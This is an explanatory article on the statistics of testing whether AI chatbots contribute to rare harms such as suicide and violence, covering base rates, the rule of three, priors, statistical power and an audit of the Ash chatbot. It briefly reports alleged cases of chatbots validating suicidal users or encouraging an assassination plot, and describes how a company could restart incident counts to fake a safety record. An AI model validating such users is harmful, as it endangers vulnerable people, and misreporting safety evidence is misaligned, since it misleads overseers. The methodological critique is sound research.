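# Testing whether an AI system contributes to rare human acts of harm: base rates, statistical power and what a null result excludes

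## What is being tested, and how rare the events are

Human-mediated harm is harm that occurs only if a person acts after, or with the help of, an AI system's output. A suicide that follows months of conversation with a chatbot can be human-mediated harm, and so can an assault or a terrorist attack that someone planned with a model's help. By contrast, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian does harm directly, with no human decision in between. Companies, courts, regulators and bereaved families want to know whether a given system makes human acts of harm more frequent. That is a question for epidemiology, the study of how often health events occur in populations and why. The main difficulty is that almost nobody carries out such an act in any one year, with or without an AI system. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study rare side effects of drugs.

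### From an output to an act

The first step is that a system produces some text. A person reads it, and it changes a belief, a mood, an intention, or the practical ability to carry out an intention the person already had. Later, perhaps after weeks, the person decides and acts, and the act succeeds or fails. Other causes, such as illness, alcohol, a lost job, a weapon in the house or a chance call from a friend, also affect every step. Any step can fail to lead to the next, so a bad output need not lead to a death. An output can also lower the risk, for example by persuading someone to ring a crisis line.

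*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) gathers 18 reported cases of the kind of event meant here, as raw material for simulated conversations. They include teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots that allegedly validated their feelings without pointing them to help, a man whose plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II was allegedly encouraged by a companion chatbot, and a 35-year-old man whose attachment to a chatbot allegedly ended in aggression against his family and the police. The paper treats AI as a contributor in all 18 cases. This causal claim remains an allegation, because a transcript of what came before an act does not show what the person would have done without the system.

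The final steps leading to harm usually happen off the platform. A provider holds only text, and a user who dies stops writing, just like one who loses interest or moves to a competitor. Deaths are recorded in a civil register under a legal name, assaults in police files and overdoses in hospital records, and none of these normally show which chatbot the person used. Someone has to connect them to the provider's records, and often nobody does. Epidemiologists call this a problem of ascertainment, which is whether the people counting events find out about those that happened. Here, they also need a record of each event's link to the AI system.

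### Three claims that sound alike

The statement "no harm has been observed" can be true but worth little as evidence, depending on how many people were observed, for how long, and whether a harm would have come to light. Suppose 1,000 ordinary adults use a chatbot for a month in a trial, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. At the world suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of suicides in that trial is 0.0075. Researchers would have to run more than 130 such trials to expect a single death.

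"The system does not raise the risk" is a much stronger claim, because it compares the actual world with one in which the same people never used the system. No finite amount of data can establish that the difference is exactly zero. The claim also covers only the average effect. A system that caused 1,000 suicides and prevented 1,000 others would leave the overall rate unchanged, but most people would not call it harmless.

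A study can establish that any rise in risk is below a stated size. Such a claim needs a number, a population, a period and a level of confidence, such as "with 95% confidence, this system adds fewer than 5 suicides per 100,000 adult users a year". A reader can then judge whether the bound is low enough to be useful. Five per 100,000 is more than half of the world's suicide rate, so a company that had shown only this much would have excluded only a disastrous increase.

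A count of incidents does not show whether a product causes harm unless it is compared with the number expected without the product. It is easy to draw a conclusion without that comparison, as a developer does by calling the product safe after seeing no incidents, or a critic does by saying it kills after reading about several deaths.

### Base rate, person-year, relative risk, excess risk

Four terms carry most of the argument, and one invented example covers them all.

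Suppose that 200,000 people use a chatbot for a full year, and researchers compare them with 200,000 non-users who are alike in every other respect that matters. A *person-year* is one person observed for one year, or twelve people observed for a month each, so each group contributes 200,000 person-years. During that year, 20 of the non-users and 24 of the users die by suicide.

The *base rate*, also called the background rate, is how often the event happens in a defined population and period, whatever its cause. For the non-users it is 20 in 200,000, or 10 per 100,000 person-years. For the users the rate is 12 per 100,000 person-years. The *relative risk* is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, which is 12 / 10 = 1.2, a rise of 20%. The *excess risk* is the rate among the exposed minus the rate the same people would have had without the system. Nobody can observe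 that second rate, so the non-users' rate serves as an estimate. This gives an excess of 2 per 100,000 person-years, or 4 deaths among the users.

A single formula ties these together:

excess risk = base rate × (relative risk − 1)

The same relative risk therefore adds very different numbers of deaths in populations with different base rates. A relative risk of 1.2 adds 2 deaths per 100,000 person-years when the base rate is 10 per 100,000, and 80 when it is 400. Readers need the base rate to convert "a 20% increase" into added deaths per 100,000, and the number of users to convert that rate into total deaths per year.

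(Four extra deaths out of 24 would not convince a statistician, incidentally. Chance alone produces gaps of that size all the time.)

### Current base rates

The right figure for predicting how many suicides will occur in a group of users is the crude rate (all suicides divided by all people) among people like them. The UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 3* (2026) gives a crude rate of 9.2 per 100,000 for the world in 2021. *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a notice from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, gives a slightly lower figure of 8.9. That figure is age-standardised, or age-adjusted, which means it is reweighted to a standard mix of ages so that places and years can be compared fairly. The crude rate is also higher in the United States, where CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury* gives 14.4 for 2024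 and *Suicide Deaths*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives an age-adjusted rate of 13.7.

Young people need a separate row in the table. Suicide was the third leading cause of death worldwide at ages 15 to 29 in 2021, according to WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021*. For the United States, the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *National suicide rate remains stable* gives a rate for ages 15 to 34, but that range includes people in their thirties, so it is a poor substitute for an adolescent rate. A study of 13- to 17-year-olds should calculate the rate for exactly those ages from the CDC's public database of fatal injuries.

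Suicide attempts are far more common than suicide deaths and much harder to count. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* reports that 2.2 million American adults attempted suicide in 2024, a figure based on self-reports in a household survey. Emergency departments record about 616,000 visits a year for self-harm, but the two measures differ because one person can make several visits and self-harm need not involve any wish to die. The survey figure rose by nearly half from 1.5 million in 2023, while the suicide rate at ages 15 to 34 fell by 4% over the same year, according to AFSP.

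Homicide statistics count victims, but the test concerns killers' chatbot use. One killer may have several victims, and one victim may have several killers, so the victim rate only approximates the rate at which people kill. The world rate comes from the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 16* (2026), and the American rate from FBI data in Axios' *FBI* (2026). For serious violence short of killing, Kiowa County Press' *Violent crime in US fell at record pace in 2025* gives the FBI's rate of aggravated assault, which counts offences known to the police.

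Terrorist and mass-casualty attacks are an exception to the pattern. Analysts usually count them individually, and the count depends on the definition they use. UN figures in NE Herald's *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* show that in 2021 armed conflict and terrorism together killed fewer people than homicide, which had a rate of 5.8 per 100,000. This puts only a loose upper limit on deaths from terrorism, because war probably caused most of the combined deaths. If a country the size of the United States had ten attacks in a year (an invented number), the rate would be about 0.003 attacks per 100,000 people, and biological attacks are rarer still.

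| Event | Population | Year | Rate per 100,000 people a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide deaths | World | 2021 | 9.2 (727,000 deaths) | UN Statistics Division |
| Suicide deaths | United States | 2024 | 14.4 (48,824 deaths) | CDC |
| Suicide deaths | United States, ages 15–34 | 2024 | 15.2 | AFSP |
| Suicide attempts, self-reported | United States, adults | 2024 | about 830 (calculation: 2.2 million among some 265 million adults) | CDC |
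| Homicide victims | World | 2024 | 5.1 | UN Statistics Division |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | United States | 2025 | 4.1 | Axios |
| Aggravated assault, offences | United States | 2025 | 238 | Kiowa County Press |
| Deaths from terrorism and armed conflict together | World | 2021 | below 5.8; no separate rate for attacks | NE Herald |

The years in the table matter because a base rate two years old can be badly wrong. The American murder rate fell by 18.5% between 2024 and 2025, and the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) shows that the preliminary number of murders fell another 23% in the first half of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025.

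A base rate counts events whatever their cause, so a recent one may already include the effects of AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The world suicide figure is for 2021, when there were almost no chatbots of this kind, whereas the American figure for 2024 includes any effect they had, good or bad.

The suicide figures are also less certain than one decimal place suggests. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports that only 86 of 183 member states have death registration good enough to use directly. For the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides, the figures come from statistical models. Even where registration is good, officials sometimes record a suicide as an accident or a death of undetermined intent, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher than the recorded one.

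### The rate depends on who is in the population

A national average covers groups with very different risks. Worldwide, the male suicide rate in 2021 was 12.4 per 100,000 and the female rate was 5.9. The gap is wider among Americans aged 75 and over, at 40.7 for men and 5.1 for women (Garnett and Zehner, 2025, *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*). Homicide rates vary even more by region, from 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia to 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

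Psychiatric history affects the suicide rate more than any of this. *The effect of the SAFE intervention on post-discharge suicidal behavior* (Madsen, Erlangsen and colleagues, 2023) followed adults in the Copenhagen region for up to six months after they left a psychiatric ward. It compared patients from a centre that had a new follow-up programme with matched patients from neighbouring centres. The suicide rates were 538 and 420 per 100,000 person-years, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even the lower rate is about 29 times the general rate for Europe and Northern America (calculation). The paper also cites earlier research that put the suicide rate in the first week after discharge at more than 100 times that of people who have never been admitted.

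The study also shows why researchers count person-years rather than people. Each group had 7,604 discharges, and following each for a full six months would have given about 3,800 person-years. The published rates imply only about 2,600 (calculation), because follow-up stopped when a patient returned to hospital, died, emigrated or reached the outcome under study. A rate computed per discharge would have understated the risk.

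The next table converts suicide rates into the number of suicides a researcher should expect in 10,000 person-years if the AI system under test has no effect.

| Population | Suicides per 100,000 person-years | Expected in 10,000 person-years (calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| World, everyone (2021) | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| United States, everyone (2024) | 14.4 | 1.4 |
| United States, men aged 75 and over (2023) | 40.7 | 4.1 |
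| Copenhagen region, first six months after psychiatric discharge (2018–2020) | 420 to 538 | 42 to 54 |

The last row is based on 25 deaths in total, so its true value could easily be 50% lower or higher. Even then, it would be very different from the value in the first row.

People with suicidal thoughts fall somewhere in between. About 14.3 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2024, according to the CDC. If all 48,824 people who died by suicide that year had been among them, which is certainly an overestimate, the group's rate would have been about 340 per 100,000 (calculation). More than 99.6% of the group would not have died by suicide that year, so the event is rare even among people at high risk.

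### What coincidence alone produces

Large AI systems have so many users that rare events happen among them constantly. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in September 2025, a figure that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite. Take a system half as large again, with 1.2 billion weekly users, and suppose that they die by suicide at about the world rate of 9 per 100,000 a year:

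1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

Even if the AI system had no effect, these deaths would number nearly 300 a day. If the system raised the risk by 1% (a relative risk of 1.01), the excess would be 0.09 deaths per 100,000 person-years, or 1,080 additional deaths a year.

Chatbot users differ from the general population in ways that affect their suicide rate. They need a device and a connection, and 73% of the world's suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries, where fewer people have both. Few users are small children, who almost never die by suicide, and this raises the users' rate above the crude rate for everyone. The very old, who have the highest suicide rate in the United States, probably use chatbots less, which lowers the users' rate. People who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or in distress raise it. The net effect is hard to estimate, and it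 surely differs between a coding assistant and a companion app.

UN News (2025) reports 4.0 suicides per 100,000 people in the Eastern Mediterranean, the lowest rate of any WHO region, and 14.5 in Europe and Northern America. (The article prints "Northern Africa" instead of "Northern America", evidently by mistake, since its next sentence lists Northern Africa among the lowest rates.) At those rates, the same 1.2 billion users would have between 48,000 and 174,000 suicides a year, and a 1% rise would mean between 480 and 1,740 extra deaths a year.

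Tens of thousands of users would die by suicide each year even if the system had no effect, so a user's death is not by itself evidence that the system caused it. A disturbing transcript does not settle the question either, because people who are thinking about suicide tend to mention it in whatever they write. OpenAI estimates that a small share of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. If one in twenty of the 108,000 had mentioned such thoughts to the chatbot, there would be 5,400 deaths a year with a painful conversation on record, even if the chatbot caused none of them. What the system wrote in reply can still matter a great deal in judging an individual case.

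If the relative risk is 1.01, then 1,080 of 109,080 deaths, or about 1%, are excess deaths. This is also the probability that the system caused a randomly chosen user's death, assuming that it prevents no deaths, since prevented deaths would offset some of those it causes. At a relative risk of 2, the probability would be 50%.

A 1% rise, however, would be too small for any clinical trial to detect and would still mean more than a thousand extra deaths a year. A system's effect, if it has one, can therefore be tiny in relative terms and still amount to many deaths.

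The effect is hard to see even with a user base this large. With 108,000 expected deaths, the yearly total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 330 (the square root of the expected number). An excess of 1,080 would stand out clearly from that variation if someone counted every death and knew the base rate exactly, but nobody does. Switching from the age-standardised world rate of 8.9 to the crude rate of 9.2 raises the expected total by 3,600 deaths, more than three times the excess.

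## What it means to observe no events

The month-long trial of 1,000 adults described earlier would usually record no suicides even if the chatbot were very dangerous. If the chatbot multiplied the risk of suicide by ten, the expected number of suicides would be only 0.075, and about 93% of such trials would end without one (calculation).

A count of zero excludes rates so high that a death would almost certainly have occurred. A short calculation gives the lowest of these rates.

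### The rule of three

Suppose that a researcher observes n people and none of them has the event. Call each person's true probability of having it p. One person goes without the event with probability 1 − p. If the people are independent of one another, all n go without it with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The researcher looks for the p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

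(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides gives the exact answer:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 people this is 0.00299, or 2.99 per 1,000. To get a version that needs no calculator, take natural logarithms of the first equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np is about 2.996 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, and it gives an *upper confidence bound*, the largest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. The rule always gives a higher bound than the exact formula, but the gap matters only in small samples. With 20 people the rule gives 15% and the exact formula 14%, while with 6 people the figures are 50% and 39%.

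Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

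A small study gives a high bound because it observed few people, not because the procedure has been shown to be dangerous. The bound is a worst case, so it is a poor best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a single estimate, where n is the number of people observed. For 1,000 people, that gives 0.4 per 1,000, compared with a bound of 3 per 1,000.

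### Person-years and other confidence levels

The derivation so far counts people, and it changes slightly for person-years. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, recommends the binomial distribution (the one used above) when the denominator is patients and the Poisson distribution when it is patient-years. In the Poisson version, events occur at a rate of λ per person-year. Over T person-years the expected number is λT, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λT). Setting that to 0.05 gives

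λ = 2.996/T ≈ 3/T

The 1,000 adults in the month-long trial contribute 83.3 person-years. If none of them dies by suicide, the upper bound on the suicide rate is 3,600 per 100,000 person-years, or about 390 times the global rate (calculation).

The 3 in the formula comes from the choice of 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the researcher sets the probability of observing no events to 0.01, and the constant becomes 4.61. Many programs instead print a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error on each side and has a constant of 3.69. A rate cannot be below zero, so the interval can be wrong only on the upper side, and GraphPad's *the meaning of 95 confidence when the numerator is zero* points out that it therefore gives 97.5% confidence. Bland's table of two-sided limits in *Detecting a single event* gives 0.37% for no events in 1,000 cases, where the rule of three gives 0.30%. Two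 studies of the same size can therefore report different bounds even if both observed no events.

The table gives the observation time needed to exclude each of three rates, and the number of events that would occur among a billion users if that were the true rate.

| Rate to exclude, per person per year | Event-free person-years for 95% confidence | Event-free person-years for 99% confidence | Expected events a year among a billion users at that rate |
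|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,610 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 461,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,610,000 | 1,000 |

By calculation, observing no events in even three million person-years would not rule out a thousand events a year in a very large user base.

The last column gives expected numbers, and actual counts vary around them. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that people had misread the rule in this respect. After a study with no events, they took 3 as a 95% limit on the actual number of events in a second study of the same size. The confidence for that limit is really between 87.5% and 93.75%, and Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen suggest using a "Rule of Four" instead.

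The same equation helps in planning a study. Bland calculates that 229 observations give a 90% chance of seeing at least one event if the event happens once in 100 trials. For an event with a rate of 1 per 100,000 person-years, the same chance requires about 230,000 person-years (calculation).

### The bound includes deaths that AI had nothing to do with

For suicide and violence, the bound applies to the total rate from all causes. That total includes people who would have died without using the chatbot as well as people whose deaths it contributed to. To bound the excess risk from the chatbot, a researcher has to subtract a base rate.

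Suppose that 10,000 person-years pass without a suicide. The upper bound on the suicide rate is then 30 per 100,000 person-years. If the same people would have died by suicide at the world rate of 9.2 per 100,000 without the system, observing no suicides is compatible with the system adding as many as 20.8 per 100,000, which would more than triple the rate (relative risk 3.3; calculation).

A larger study would not solve this, because a count of zero becomes implausible as the study grows. At a rate of 9.2 per 100,000 person-years, the expected number of suicides reaches three after about 32,600 person-years, and the chance of seeing none is then only 5%. In 300,000 person-years the expected number is 27.6, and the chance of seeing none is about one in a trillion (calculation). A company that reported no suicides in 300,000 person-years of ordinary adult use would not have shown that its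 users' suicide rate is below 1 per 100,000, because by far the most likely explanation would be that it never learned of the deaths.

So the lower two rows of the table cannot apply to suicide in the general population, because deaths would occur long before the study had enough person-years. To learn whether a system raises the rate by 20% or 50%, researchers have to compare the number of deaths in two groups. The rule of three is more useful for events with almost no background rate, such as mass-casualty attacks, because the total rate and the excess are nearly the same, though interpreting a few years without an attack has its own difficulties.

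Drug researchers have faced the same problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of whether an inhaled painkiller affects the liver. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver event, the researchers could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected 16 such events from the patients' other illnesses and treatments, so they added a control group of similar size that did not get the drug.

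### Starting from an opinion about the rate

A 95% confidence level means that if the true rate is above the bound, a study of that size will find no events less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To claim that, an analyst must start with some opinion about which rates are plausible.

Bayesian statistics represents the opinion as a *prior distribution*, a spread of probability over the possible rates before the data arrive. Updating the prior with the data gives a *posterior distribution*. For a proportion, the usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* events among *a* + *b* people. After *n* more people without an event, the posterior is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

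Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), show how much the prior matters. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have received a new agent without one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, gives the same bound. Winkler and colleagues then tried a prior centred on the old agent's 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%. The upper 95% point of the posterior was 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the 1.8% bound.

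Winkler and colleagues object to the uniform prior because it puts half of its probability on rates above 50%, and no radiologist believes a contrast agent is that likely to have such a high rate. Other priors that statisticians call "noninformative" give different answers, and one family of them can push the bound arbitrarily close to zero. The choice of prior is therefore never neutral, and Winkler and colleagues want analysts to state what they know and publish the whole posterior. Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior among the noninformative ones, in part because it agrees with the rule of three. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, goes further than either group in finding no acceptable classical treatment of a zero count, and derives limits under several priors.

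Winkler and colleagues also show that a high bound is not always the cautious choice, because a high bound on a test's false-positive rate can make a serious illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, and using that bound as the rate gives a 1.8% probability that she had the disease. Winkler and colleagues' own best estimate of the rate gives 5.3%.

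The choice of prior can matter just as much for a chatbot. With no suicides in 10,000 person-years, a flat prior on the rate gives an upper 95% point of 30 per 100,000, as before. A prior equivalent to observing 9 suicides in 100,000 person-years, about the world rate, lowers that point to 13.1 (calculation, using a gamma distribution, the counterpart for Poisson rates of the beta distribution).

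The second bound is much lower mainly because of the prior, which alone put it at 14.4. The 10,000 person-years lowered it by only 1.3. The prior also assumes that the chatbot's users die at about the ordinary rate, which is what a critic of the chatbot disputes. An informative prior is defensible if it rests on evidence about similar products. Anyone who uses one should also publish the flat-prior result, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance came from the new data.

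The *likelihood ratio* measures the evidence from the data alone, apart from prior beliefs. It divides the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates it for a benchmark of 520 prompts that produced no harmful output. That result is 0.77 times as probable at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 44% (calculation), only slightly below the original 50%.

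### Zero out of what? The Ash audit

When no events are observed, the upper bound on the rate per unit is smaller if the researcher counts smaller units. Suppose that 1,000 people use a companion app for a year, hold 200 conversations each, and none dies by suicide. The bound is 3/200,000 per conversation, or 1.5 per 100,000. This cannot be compared with the world suicide rate of 9.2 per 100,000, which is per person-year. The bound per person-year is 3/1,000, or 300 per 100,000, more than 30 times the world rate (calculation). A claim about people needs people or person-years in the denominator, while a claim about how a system responds to a situation needs the number of times that situation arose.

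*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash, shows how much depends on this choice. It covers 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it. The transcripts are private to protect users, so outsiders cannot repeat the labelling.

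Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot should point a user at risk to a crisis line, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and triggers a banner with crisis resources. The researchers wanted to know how often a user at risk received neither. They drew 600 conversations at random from the 20,000, and clinicians read them without seeing the automatic systems' results. Six conversations contained signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and in all six the chatbot had given crisis resources.

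The paper derives from this an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.50%, on the share of all conversations in which someone at risk received no crisis resources. The arithmetic is correct, but only 1% of the conversations involved any risk. A chatbot that never offered crisis resources would therefore have failed in only about 1% of all conversations, which is about twice the bound.

For a user in crisis, the relevant denominator is six:

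1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

Ash could fail in 39% of at-risk conversations and still have a one-in-twenty chance of no failures in six. The paper reports that its automatic judge flagged all six conversations, and gives a two-sided interval of 54.1% to 100% for that result. Calculated the same way, Ash's failure rate in at-risk conversations could be as high as 45.9%, and the bound for all conversations would be 0.61% instead of 0.50%.

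The researchers also knew of failures in the 20,000 conversations from which the sample came. They ran the judge, a language model, four times on each conversation, and it flagged 800 in total. Ash's classifier had already flagged 456 of those, and clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In three of the 80, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent, the chatbot had given no crisis resources. A random sample of 600 from the 20,000 would miss all three about 91% of the time (calculation), so a sample with no failures was the expected result even though the system sometimes failed.

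| Failures | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 random conversations | at most 0.50% (one-sided 95% bound) |
| 0 | 6 at-risk conversations in that sample | at most 39% (one-sided 95% bound; calculation) |
| 3 | 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| 3 | 800 conversations flagged by the judge | 0.38% |
| 3 | 80 confirmed at-risk conversations that the classifier had missed | 3.75% (calculation) |

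The three failures give a failure rate of 0.015% to 3.75%, a 250-fold range, depending on the denominator. The last row covers only conversations that got past one safeguard, so it probably overstates the failure rate for at-risk users in general. The 0.38% has a different problem, because its denominator of 800 includes many conversations that the judge flagged by mistake.

The audit counted missing crisis messages, so none of these figures is a death rate. A missing message is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. In one of the three failures, the user later wrote that the urge to cut had gone away, and Ash had given that user crisis resources a week earlier. Someone can also receive a hotline number and die the same night. The researchers did not follow users after the conversations. Even if they had followed 20,000 different people for a month each, they would have expected only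 0.24 suicides at the American rate, and observing none would have left an upper bound of 180 per 100,000 person-years (calculation).

Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that 600 conversations cannot reveal rare kinds of failure. The audit is good evidence that Ash usually responds to signs of risk, but it cannot support a claim that Ash's users are less likely to die.

### When the assumptions fail

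The rule of three treats n as a count of independent observations. Ten conversations with one user are not ten independent observations, because the user's mood, vocabulary and problems carry over from one to the next. Survey statisticians handle this by converting n into an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and ρ measures how alike one user's conversations are, from 0 to 1. If 600 conversations come from 60 users with ten each, and ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is 109 and the bound rises from 0.5% to about 2.8%. If ρ is 1, the effective sample is 60 and the bound is 5% (calculation). The correction is rough when there are no events, because the data can't be used to estimate ρ. Sampling one conversation per user is safer.

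Different users are not fully independent either, because they all talk to the same model. An update that makes the model more willing to agree with delusions affects everyone on the same day. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how a shared cause can invalidate a calculation that assumes independence. It considers AI agents that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task. Suppose there are two milestones, and each has a 1% chance of success when tested separately. If they are independent, an agent with one attempt at each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the task. But if a single hidden factor makes every attempt in a campaign succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 in 100. Separate tests of each milestone would look the same in both cases.

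Their paper also shows that the same set of failed tests can support very different claims about repeated attempts. After ten failed tests at each of four milestones, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that the chance of completion is at most 1%. That bound covers up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A per-attempt bound is little help in estimating the risk from a determined user unless evaluators also specify how often that user can try again and what the user loses with each failure.

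The second assumption, a constant rate, is hard to defend for a product that changes every few months. If 300,000 person-years without an event cover three model versions equally, the bound of 1 per 100,000 applies to the average of the three. The newest version alone has 100,000 person-years, which gives a bound of 3 per 100,000. If that version has instead been out for only a few weeks and has 10,000 person-years, the bound is 30 per 100,000 (calculation). Pooling the versions is reasonable only if there is reason to think that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. The 0.50% from the Ash audit is likewise an average over September and December, and would hide any difference between them.

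A company can also misuse a version change to restart its count. Suppose it discards its record after each death, claiming to have fixed the product, and advertises the first run without a death that is long enough to support the bound it wants. Even if the true rate equals that bound and the fixes have no effect, each restart has a 5% chance of producing such a run. After 20 restarts, the chance of at least one such run is 64% (calculation). The earlier deaths belong in the published record, together with the evidence that the fix worked.

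Finally, the bound applies only to people like those in the sample. The Ash audit covers users who had agreed to share their data for research, and the paper notes that they may differ from other users in distress, trust or engagement. The problem is worse in a clinical trial that turns away suicidal applicants, because they are the people in whom the event is most likely. A low bound for a whole sample can also coexist with a high rate in a small group. For example, a bound of 1 per 100,000 for all users is compatible with a rate of 100 per 100,000 among the most vulnerable 1%.

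The meaning of a zero count also depends on what the researchers looked for and how thoroughly they looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a claim of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the study followed and for how long. If the researchers missed some events, the true bound is higher than 3/n. A count of zero suicides also does not rule out harms that nobody thought to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this last problem with a method for bounding, as testing continues, the probability that the next output contains a failure substantively different from all earlier ones. The method works on a system's outputs and the data around them, so it would miss a harm that appears only in what a user does weeks later.

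## How large a comparative study must be

A study that compares deaths among chatbot users and non-users can give the wrong result by chance in two ways. If the chatbot is harmless, more users than non-users may still happen to die, which gives a *false positive*. If the chatbot does raise the risk, the two groups may still happen to have similar numbers of deaths, which gives a *false negative*.

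Researchers choose the false-positive rate in advance. At the usual 5% significance level, one in twenty studies of a chatbot that has no effect would find a statistically significant difference. If the test is two-sided, half of those false positives would point to harm and half to a benefit. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Trials commonly aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing such an effect. Power is specific to one outcome and one effect size, so a trial with 90% power to detect a small change in mood may have almost no power to detect a doubling of suicides.

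### The formula for two rare rates

Suppose researchers observe each group for T person-years, and the suicide rate is r0 without the chatbot and r1 with it. They should expect r0 × T suicides in the first group and r1 × T in the second, a gap of (r1 − r0) × T. The observed gap will vary by chance around that figure, with a standard deviation of √((r0 + r1) × T).

The difference is statistically significant if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the expected gap has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, which makes 2.80 in all:

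(r1 − r0) × T = 2.80 × √((r0 + r1) × T)

Squaring both sides and solving for T gives the person-years needed in each group:

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r0 + r1) / (r1 − r0)²

The first bracket comes to 7.85. For 90% power, 0.84 becomes 1.28 and the study has to be about a third larger.

At a base rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, close to the American rate, detecting a doubling to 28 requires 7.85 × 0.00042 / 0.00014², or about 168,000 person-years in each group. Detecting a 20% rise, from 14 to 16.8, requires about 3.1 million. This effect is a fifth as large, but the study must be about 18 times as big because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

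The table gives the result for several relative risks and two base rates (all calculations, at 5% two-sided significance and 80% power).

| Relative risk to detect | Expected deaths, unexposed group | Expected deaths, exposed group | Person-years per group at 14 per 100,000 | Person-years per group at 9 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 56,000 | 87,000 |
| 2 | 24 | 47 | 168,000 | 262,000 |
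| 1.5 | 78 | 118 | 561,000 | 872,000 |
| 1.2 | 432 | 518 | 3.1 million | 4.8 million |
| 1.1 | 1,650 | 1,810 | 11.8 million | 18.3 million |
| 1.01 | 158,000 | 159,000 | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |

The expected deaths depend only on the relative risk, whatever the base rate. A study's power therefore comes from the number of deaths it records, and a lower base rate means that researchers have to observe more people to record them. (The first row is rough, since the formula relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few deaths.)

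If the base rate is 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a study needs about 1.4 billion person-years in each group to detect one extra death per million users a year. Completing the study in one year would therefore take about 2.8 billion people, more than twice the 1.2 billion users of the system in the earlier example.

These figures also assume that nobody in the comparison group uses a chatbot, which is hard to arrange when so many people already use one. If a chatbot doubles the risk but half of the comparison group uses one, the rates to compare are 21 and 28 per 100,000 instead of 14 and 28. The study then needs 785,000 person-years per group, nearly five times as many (calculation).

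### Randomised trials of chatbot use

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which product, so at the start the groups differ only by luck. Researchers have run several such trials with chatbots, but all are tiny compared with the figures in the table.

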